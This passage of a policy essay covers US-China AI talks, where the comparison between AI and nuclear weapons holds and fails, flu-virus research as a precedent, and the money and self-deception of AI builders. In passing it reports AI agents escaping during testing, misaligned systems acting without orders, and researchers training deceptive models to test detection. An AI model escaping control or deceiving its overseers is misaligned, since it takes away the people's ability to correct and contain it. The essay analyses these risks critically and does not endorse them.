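In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, China had shown little interest in talking about AI safety. But during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the two sides agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

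On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi were due to continue the talks in Shenzhen the following week. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that after their September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by the eve of the Shenzhen summit who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

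None of these announced measures limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still help by keeping one side from mistaking the other's escaped agents for an attack.

### Misuse and loss of control

People who say they fear Chinese AI may mean that the Chinese government will misuse AI it controls, or that a Chinese system will escape everyone's control. An American lead helps fairly directly against misuse, because it makes it harder for China to dominate other countries with its AI. The lead does less for people inside China, since a model two years out of date may be good enough for surveillance. The lead also doesn't protect anyone from misuse by Americans.

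If the fear is loss of control, the AI's country of origin hardly matters, because an American system that escaped would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. A lead helps only if the leading country uses the time to make AI safe and then finds a way to keep others safe too. Joint restraint, by contrast, reduces the danger in both countries.

A lead may make joint restraint easier or harder. Anthropic says safety talks with China are most promising when the United States has a large advantage, since it can then offer or withhold more. But a trailing country may see any limit as a way to keep it behind. In one of the race models described earlier, the trailing state kept racing even when the leader paused.

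In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that thinks these two outcomes are equally bad will build superintelligence.

Now suppose the 20% is a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence and a 15% chance of Chinese dominance. Building is then better only if Chinese dominance is more than a third as bad as losing control. Someone who believes the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues recall, would build, but Arthur Compton, who said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending humanity, presumably would not.

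The 20% could also change. If an agreement both sides could verify brought it below 10%, even a government that thought the two outcomes equally bad should hold back. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about American dominance, and American talk of "robust military superiority" gives them a reason to think it more likely.

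## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

People who argue about AI and China borrow much of their language from the nuclear age. Analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but according to the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the comparison partly because people in AI already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence.

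They use it to support very different conclusions:

- Building was justified. Allied physicists feared a German bomb, so AI developers may build what they fear to keep someone worse from building it first.
- Builders lose control of their work. The physicists made the bomb, and politicians and generals decided what to do with it.
- A state should run a crash program. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to Congress, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".
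- Treaties can work. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an equivalent for AI of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalled.

A difference between AI and the bomb may defeat one of these arguments and barely affect another. For example, the Allies' war with Germany matters a great deal to whether building the bomb was justified, but very little to whether inspectors could count AI chips.

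### The bomb builders' reasons

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons people gave for building something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found those reasons "eerily similar" to what AI developers say today.

One reason for building the bomb was that it seemed inevitable. Rhodes wrote that the scientific method doesn't filter for benevolence, and that fission was a fact about the world that scientists had finally discovered. Another reason was fear that the enemy would build one, as in the memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Tallarita also lists national pride, because governments came to treat the bomb as a mark of power. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat who worked on nuclear proliferation, found that nuclear states never persuaded other countries that only the nuclear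 states' security justified having such weapons.

Another factor was disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy inside atoms could destroy the earth, but he didn't think it likely. Tallarita recognizes the same disbelief in himself. He read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about AI risk for years, yet the idea that AI could kill everyone hasn't meaningfully changed his life.

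These reasons don't all apply to the same people. Soddy never built a bomb, and national pride better explains why governments later wanted one than why refugees from Hitler worked on the first. The argument from inevitability also fails to separate discovery from construction. Nobody could have kept fission hidden for long, but a bomb took enormous factories, and a government had to choose to pay for them. Superintelligence is more like the bomb than like fission in this respect.

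Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone is extremely likely to build it, for some of the same reasons that people built nuclear weapons. The similarity is good evidence of how builders think but weak evidence that nobody can stop them, because it comes from one case, in which the builders went ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that some of them warn about relying on a single case.

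### Eight points of comparison

The Allied physicists knew that their enemy was Germany. AI builders have feared Google, OpenAI, Elon Musk and China, which are less clearly enemies, since none of them is at war with the people who fear it. American worries about losing an AI race to China began in 2017, according to Transformer, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Many governments have similar industrial ambitions. However, AI builders can be more certain that their competition is real. AI companies sell their models, so their rivals can see roughly how far they have got, whereas the physicists knew little about the German bomb project.

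Gibbons names nuclear and AI safety as one of three parts of the comparison that need more analysis, along with command and control and the Manhattan Project framing. A bomb has no aims of its own, but it can explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, so engineers have to make sure that it always works when someone with authority orders it to and never otherwise. That is difficult, but everyone agrees on what a failure would be. AI developers can't yet define failure as precisely, and a misaligned system might behave well during testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 people who work on AI, nuclear weapons and national security. They thought the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons were comparatively well understood, while those of AI were uncertain and still changing.

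The American government paid for the atomic bomb and owned it, whereas private companies pay for most AI research and sell the results. Having customers gives a company reasons to hurry that General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, didn't have. Private companies are also subject to ordinary company and liability law, which participants at the federation's meeting thought the government should use.

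Private ownership also affects who is in command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons points out that the heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also decide alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison helpful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person to approve any first use of nuclear weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries already involve several people in the decision. A similar rule for AI ought to be easier to accept, because no company has to release a model within minutes, while the usual argument for letting a president decide alone is that there may be only minutes to answer an attack.

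The comparison fails on public release, because companies release AI models to the public and nobody has ever put a nuclear bomb on sale. Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche, who study nuclear policy, wrote in a Foreign Affairs article quoted by Gibbons that "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful and widely usable technology. Once a model is released, the harm depends on what its users do. But release also lets outsiders find faults in the model, which nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do for the bomb. Holding a model back protects only against misuse by customers, since a system can also escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

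AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which takes rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once a developer releases the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Soviet spies stole plans of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz reports Toby Ord's argument that if secrets leaked to spies even from Los Alamos, an AI team can't plan to leave its safety work until it has almost finished, because its rivals will be close behind.

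Uranium and advanced chips are both physical, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Several of the researchers whom Hatz reviewed therefore want governments to control chips much as they control uranium. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and controlling them can't recall a model whose weights are already public. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given strength, so inspectors would have to keep changing the amount they looked for.

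Governments could share nuclear power without sharing bombs, which was the idea behind President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program in 1953. The separation was never perfect, because a country can divert uranium from power stations to weapons. AI may allow no separation at all, because the same model can help design a drug or a pathogen. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI policy based on nuclear weapons is flawed from the start because AI is such a general technology. At the least, countries would give up more by halting AI progress than by giving up nuclear weapons, because they might lose medicines that better AI would have helped design.

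The bomb project also had a moment of success, the test of 16 July 1945. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that AI "is not a discrete project with a clear endpoint". Physicists at Los Alamos who meant to raise their doubts after the test knew what they were waiting for, though by then it was too late. AI researchers who mean to reconsider when superintelligence is near may find that nobody agrees on when that is. If recursive self-improvement is fast enough, most of the progress toward superintelligence could happen in a few months, and people might not recognize it until afterward.

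| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1939–1945 | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known wartime enemy | Yes, Germany | No, only rivals in peacetime | No |
| Device can act against its maker | No | Yes, if misaligned | No |
| Who builds it | A state, in secret | Private companies with customers | Only for the power of a few individuals |
| Public release | None | Routine | No |
| Copying | Slow, even with stolen plans | Fast, once the weights are out | Only for training a model from scratch |
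| Materials to track | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Partly |
| Peacetime benefits | Mostly from separate uses, such as power | From the same models that pose the danger | Weakly |
| Moment of success | One test | None so far | Not unless progress becomes very sudden |

### As a defense of building

The bomb project supports the modest claim that a person can reasonably start dangerous work for fear of a rival, even if the rival turns out not to be doing the same work. People who defend building superintelligence usually need a stronger claim, and the comparison can mislead them.

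Frisch and Peierls thought the best answer to a German bomb was to threaten to use a similar one. That reasoning depends on owners controlling their weapons. It made sense in 1940 because a British bomb would have stayed in storage until somebody gave an order. A misaligned superintelligence might act without orders, so a company or government that answers a rival's system with one of its own may add to the danger without gaining any protection.

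The comparison is more useful to builders who fear misuse of models that people can still control. If a rival may soon have AI that is very good at hacking, there is a real case for using similar AI first to find and fix security flaws.

### As a warning to builders

*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore considerable responsibility. An earlier Common Dreams opinion piece emphasizes that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. Both can be right, because they fit different years. A few physicists had enormous influence in 1939 and 1940, when governments had hardly thought of a bomb, and very little in 1945, when the army had one. On this reading, AI researchers should use their influence early.

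AI builders will not necessarily lose their say as the atomic scientists did. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues worked for a government that owned the bomb, and they could not set conditions on its use. Frontier AI companies own their models and can set conditions. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that everyone concerned with AI and nuclear weapons should learn from the dispute. One lesson is that a state can punish a company that sets conditions.

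This power belongs to the company, and a single researcher at Anthropic may have no more say over the use of Claude than a physicist at Los Alamos had over the bomb. But the researcher is much freer to leave. Security officers kept Joseph Rotblat from explaining why he left, while Jacob Coxon could post his reasons on X. Secrecy was a large part of why Rotblat's resignation had so little effect, which critics overlook when they cite it to show that resignations change nothing.

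### As a plan for a state program

CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* reports that a growing number of people in government and industry want a second Manhattan Project. It also describes how the army built and guarded the secret cities where scientists made the bomb. The first project gave physicists money, a single goal and secrecy.

AI companies don't lack money. The federation's report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. The companies also have no single goal, like building the first bomb, after which a crash program could stop. A state project could offer more secrecy and guard model weights better than some companies do. But secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organization and the trust needed to cooperate with other countries, as Zaidi and Dafoe argue in a study of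 early nuclear policy that Hatz reviews. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a government project without enough caution and security could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

People who cite the Manhattan Project as a success should also count the risk of nuclear war that followed it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even.

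A better argument for a state project is that it could end the competition among American companies. Demis Hassabis once wanted a single leading team for much the same reason. But merging the companies in order to go slower would be nearly the opposite of what the commission recommended. Gibbons thinks the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash program would leave it less of both.

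### As a model for treaties

The comparison holds best for treaties, because there it requires only that governments that fear each other behave as they did over nuclear weapons, even if AI isn't much like a bomb. Hatz's main finding is that researchers learn from nuclear history even where the technologies differ. They take from it a vocabulary for rivalry, evidence that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious controls, and warnings about what fails.

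The standard warning from nuclear history is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. This history counts against the strategy of building up a lead over China and then negotiating from strength, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 and its offer still failed. But it is only one case, and the American and Soviet governments had many other disputes.

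People who want an "IAEA for AI" often confuse two kinds of verification that *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) distinguishes. The IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting material from its civilian nuclear program to weapons. Arms control treaties let countries check whether their rivals are keeping to agreed limits, sometimes with intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI would be closer to arms control, so the IAEA's record is a poor guide to whether such an agreement could work.

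Panda and McKeon add that politics has blocked nuclear verification more often than technology has. The politics of AI are harder still, because no event has yet persuaded governments of the danger as Hiroshima did. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests small steps toward shared norms instead of copying the whole nuclear system. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. This is especially true because AI is privately owned, and a government that can't limit its own companies has nothing to offer another government in exchange for restraint.

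### Research on dangerous viruses

Virus research offers a closer precedent for some AI builders' motives. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both teams feared that the wild virus might evolve the same ability and start a pandemic. They wanted to identify mutations to watch for and to help prepare vaccines. But if one of their viruses had escaped, it might have started a pandemic.

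Research may already have caused a pandemic. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to one from the 1950s, and many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Fouchier and Kawaoka's virus research is a better precedent for AI in the areas where the comparison with the bomb is weakest. A virus can spread without anyone ordering it to, infect its makers' country along with everyone else's, and do harm even when there is no enemy. Safety researchers do something very similar to this research when they deliberately train a model to deceive so that they can test ways of catching it. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it argues that people must study powerful models to learn how dangerous they are.

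Critics of the flu experiments asked how likely an escape was and whether safer experiments, such as those on single viral proteins, could have taught scientists as much. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier thought the true risk was far lower. In September 2026 Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year at 4%, which is 40 times the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Yet concern about the flu research led scientists to stop these experiments for about a year from January 2012, and led the American government to suspend funding for some of them from 2014 to 2017.

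The flu research precedent has a serious weakness because nature isn't a competitor. AI companies hurry when a rival gets ahead, but wild viruses don't mutate faster when a laboratory in Rotterdam studies them. Superintelligence, unlike wild flu, also won't exist unless somebody builds it.

Virus research is a better comparison than the bomb for people who build AI mainly to study its dangers. OpenAI's founders are more like the bomb builders, because they worried about who would own AGI. But neither the virus researchers nor the bomb builders stood to make billions of dollars from the thing they feared.

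## Money, ambition and self-deception

Some AI builders have already become billionaires, a prospect that neither the physicists who built the atomic bomb nor the virologists who altered bird flu had. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

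Someone who builds AI for money, fame or pleasure can still say, and may believe, that they must build it before someone worse does. Asking builders about their motives therefore settles little, and it is more useful to ask what each motive would lead them to do.

| Possible main cause | What it means | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and shares | People build AI because it makes them rich | They resist measures that lower the company's value, and rarely leave the industry |
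| Status | They want to be the ones who did it and who decide how it goes | They give up money more easily than control |
| Pull of the problem | The work fascinates them | They carry on when their stated reason lapses, and put off asking how people will use the result |
| Fear as a sales pitch | They voice fear to impress investors or shape laws | They warn most when it pays, and favor rules that hurt rivals more |
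| Half-belief | They state a 10% risk but don't feel it | They plan as if the risk were much smaller |

Several of these can be true of one person, and most are compatible with real fear.

### Pay, shares and promises to give them away

*Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards. Karpf kept seeing Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and wrote that Anthropic's competitors pay top engineers eight or nine figures. Pay like this may explain why so few people leave the industry, but it hardly explains why someone prefers one frontier company to another, since they all pay well.

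At least one founder privately thought about money. In a 2017 diary entry that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In emails from the same month, he worried that one man might control AGI. These motives could both be real, since a person can want a billion dollars and also fear a dictatorship.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the listing price. The idea may date back to when Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei were doctoral students. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kaplan recalls that they spent a car ride discussing which charities could do the most good. But the share prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled who will get the money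 or when. They couldn't have given much yet, because restrictions on their shares last for up to a year after the listing. If they keep the promise in full, they will still have about $4 billion each on average.

The pledge weakens the charge of greed but leaves much of the conflict of interest in place. The average founder holds about $20 billion in shares. If a slowdown cut the share price by 10%, that founder would lose $400 million personally and $1.6 billion meant for charity. Someone who hopes to cure diseases with the $1.6 billion has an unselfish reason to keep the price up. The same goes for employees. Canelakes reports that about half of them take part in a donation program in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one they pledge.

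### How interests change beliefs

Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge what is true or fair in a way that favors oneself. Neither requires lying, which makes both hard to notice in oneself.

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement while legal costs used up their money. When students learned their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists guessed about $18,600 higher than the drivers, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterward,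 the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. Knowing their roles apparently led students to read the evidence in favor of their own side.

In later versions of the experiment, warning students about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

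People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information that might contradict it. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, participants could take $6 or $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, 74% chose $5. Other participants weren't shown at first how their choice would affect the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these, 44% didn't click, and where taking $6 did hurt the stranger, only 38% chose $5. The original groups were small, but a 2023 review of similar experiments, covering more than 6,500 participants, found that 40% avoided the information.

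A founder who thinks their own company is safer is like the students who learned their roles first. The founder becomes a builder and then interprets ambiguous evidence about themselves and their rivals, with far more at stake than a student's bonus. Leaving out a test whose result might delay a product is like refusing to click the button. Outsiders should therefore look for missing or weak tests as well as false claims. METR, for example, complained that an Anthropic risk report relied on a weak survey, though haste could explain that as well as self-deception.

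The experiments don't show how large the bias is in AI companies. A student who guessed wrong lost only about a dollar, but a founder who is wrong about safety may die, and so has a stronger incentive to be right. Bias also doesn't make a belief false, since one of the two students was usually closer to the judge's award. Critics may be biased by their roles too, and a researcher whose job is to warn about AI companies may read the same evidence too harshly.

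People can deceive themselves without a financial motive. In a 1981 survey by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of the American drivers he questioned put themselves in the safer half, although they had no financial reason to think so. People at an AI company would probably still think it unusually careful even if none of them were paid in shares.

### Carlsmith's shares

After Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, someone with influence over Claude's behavior shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if they conclude that further training is unsafe.

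Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that employees can lose money by putting safety ahead of sales, and could lose a great deal if the safe decision were to drop out of the race. He thought this applied most to the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up later if he came to think he should. He wanted to donate some of the money, but said that not all his reasons were altruistic. They also included security, freedom in his career, helping his family and perhaps raising children.

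He also wondered whether companies should pay their safety staff entirely in cash. If safety researchers gave up their shares, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some good people would choose that work instead. Matching their colleagues' total pay in cash would avoid this. This seems a cheap reform for a company that says safety comes first, although a large salary also gives people a reason not to annoy their employer.

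Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said they had hardly ever thought about their shares when arguing for measures that would cost the company money. Readers answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the lawsuit experiments support this. The employee made a better point about other pressures, such as having a respected job, knowing secrets and not wanting to hurt colleagues' feelings. Paying people in cash would not reduce these pressures.

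### Discovery and a place in history

Robert Oppenheimer made his best-known remark about scientific temptation at his 1954 security hearing, while explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb once Teller and Ulam found a better design. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and people argue about what to do with it only after it works. He thought the same had happened with the atomic bomb. He could have given a strategic reason for changing his mind, since a workable design also made a Soviet hydrogen bomb more likely, but on this occasion he cited the design's technical appeal.

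Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in 2015 that he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. Nick Bostrom asked him why he did the research anyway. According to The New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." When he left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

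Hinton's two answers are some of the best evidence that fear of a worse builder can be an afterthought. When Bostrom asked why he worked on AI, Hinton cited the appeal of discovery. Eight years later, he consoled himself with the argument that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't. Hinton is only one man, and unusually candid, but Joseph Rotblat also found that scientific curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying on the atomic bomb project.

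Ambition is harder to separate from fear. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, so pay doesn't seem to explain much of what he did at that time. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their money but have arranged to keep power. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) describes a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. Founders who give away 98% of their stake can still help decide how to cast those votes.

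People might well choose this arrangement because they care more about running things than about being rich, or because they sincerely fear that ordinary shareholders would trade safety for profit. A separate trust can appoint most of Anthropic's board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Whether the arrangement protects safety depends on how the founders vote.

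### Fear as a sales pitch

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (September 2026) that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio, a communication professor, makes a milder claim in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Jacob Coxon had denied that his warning was a stunt, and Serazio answers that a warning can be both sincere and good advertising, because customers may conclude that AI capable of ending civilization can certainly handle their emails.

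Serazio's version is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on what anybody intended. But if warnings sell AI, companies should use them when they are plainly trying to sell something, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly against this:

- Anthropic's prospectus was its most important message to investors. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger a good deal.
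- Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs.
- AI stocks fell in the days around the executives' September warnings, as one of their critics, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic did not use talk of doom to sell shares. But the company can be criticized for being less frank about extinction in the prospectus, which investors relied on, than in its leaders' essays.

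Many builders also held these fears before there was much money in them. Shane Legg gave his warning in 2011, when few investors had heard of AGI. Altman's fears of 2015 are weaker evidence because, as *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, a talented executive could probably by then get attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. Early fear shows that these people didn't invent the danger to sell products, but not that the fear made them build. Legg could have feared AGI and still worked on it because he found it fascinating.

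Natasha Lennard argues in The Intercept that, whatever billionaires really believe, talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She thinks speculating about their beliefs is a waste of time. She points out that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum, and adds that the people who profit from AI will probably profit from investment in AI safety too.

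Others had made the same complaint in 2023, including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problems that regulation needs to solve. The essay *Attention on existential risk from AI* replies that such attention probably hasn't distracted people from current harms, and suggests that both sides should argue about how likely and how large each harm is. This is sensible for public debate as a whole, and outside testing and liability laws can help with both kinds of harm. It is less convincing when applied to a particular executive, who may well prefer being asked about risks in 2030 to being asked about this year's electricity bills.

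Fear might also help a company shape the law. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it used fear-mongering to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The month before, Anthropic had endorsed a California safety law, but that law's main duties apply only to large developers such as Anthropic, which makes it a poor way to keep out small startups. Karpf's suspicion that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage is harder to dismiss, because a company does gain when the law makes its rivals adopt practices it already follows.

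### Stating a risk without feeling it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think incentives explain only part of what builders do. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they note that inventors have often harmed themselves by mistake. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. They also think that people who start companies tend to be optimists, and that people in a field can get used to a terrible risk. In the middle of the twentieth century, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. Researchers studied anesthetic safety throughout, but no one was alarmed because the rate looked good compared with the rest of medicine. It later fell about a hundredfold, largely through simple monitoring.

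Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some builders don't fully believe their own forecasts. People can say one thing in public, tell themselves another and expect a third. Before cofounding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies." Yudkowsky and Soares find no grief or horror in this remark, and guess that he wasn't imagining his friends dead.

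People's tone is poor evidence of whether they believe in a danger, because surgeons and soldiers joke about death and know that it is real. Their plans are better evidence. Anthropic's founders have set no date for most of their giving, and its new charitable fund, which held shares worth about $74 billion in late November, has announced no timetable for paying anything out. If there were a serious chance of catastrophe within a few years, money meant to prevent it would do much more good now than in 2035. The founders can reply that they can't sell yet and that the shares may grow. Those are fair reasons to wait a year or so, but they will become less convincing if the fund is still waiting in 2028.

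### What people gave up and what they kept

Some people have been willing to give up pay or status for their beliefs, which someone who wanted only those things would be unlikely to do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-criticism agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon also left Anthropic before his shares had vested. The commentator Andrew Doyle also lists Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and quit in February 2026, intending to study poetry.

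Other resignations are harder to interpret. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and said his age was one of his reasons. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. His move is consistent with real concern about which company builds AI, but it also kept him in a highly paid job at a leading AI company. People who resign are also a small and unusual group, so their sincerity is weak evidence about the sincerity of colleagues who stay.

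Companies have made sacrifices too. Anthropic held back its first Claude model and risked a contract worth up to $200 million in its dispute with the Pentagon. Canelakes reports that it has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Brockman, by contrast, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI.

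AI developers who say they fear the technology have often set that fear aside when it conflicted with a product launch or a proposed law. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a much milder California bill, saying it would slow innovation. Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his own company. The Washington Post reported the same year that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

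Anthropic's stock market listing is the largest recent test. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, so it had no urgent need for cash. A defender could still argue that a careful company needs money to stay at the frontier, since Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz also reports that the prospectus treats recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Fear of losing to rivals is therefore a reason to do what Anthropic's leaders fear most, and shareholders now have a reason to hold them to it.

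### Motive and justification

None of this shows whether building is right. Exposing a bad motive doesn't refute an argument whose premises people can check for themselves. If a greedy founder's arrival lowered the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20%, the world would be safer, whatever the founder wanted.

A builder's motives matter when outsiders have to take the builder's word. Outsiders can look at the other companies to check whether somebody else would build superintelligence, but the claim that this builder would be safer is harder to check because it is partly a forecast of the builder's own conduct. Money and ambition are good reasons to discount that forecast, and the experiments give some reason to discount it even when the builder is honest.

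Sincere belief can be dangerous too. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport doesn't believe in the extinction risk. But the more he talks to sources connected to the AI companies, the more he thinks that a real commitment to futurist ideas drives much of the companies' irresponsible behavior. If he is right, lower profits might not slow the companies much. People who wrongly believe they are saving the world from a worse builder may carry on at a loss, when people who build AI only for money would have a reason to stop.

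## Conditions for slowing down or stopping

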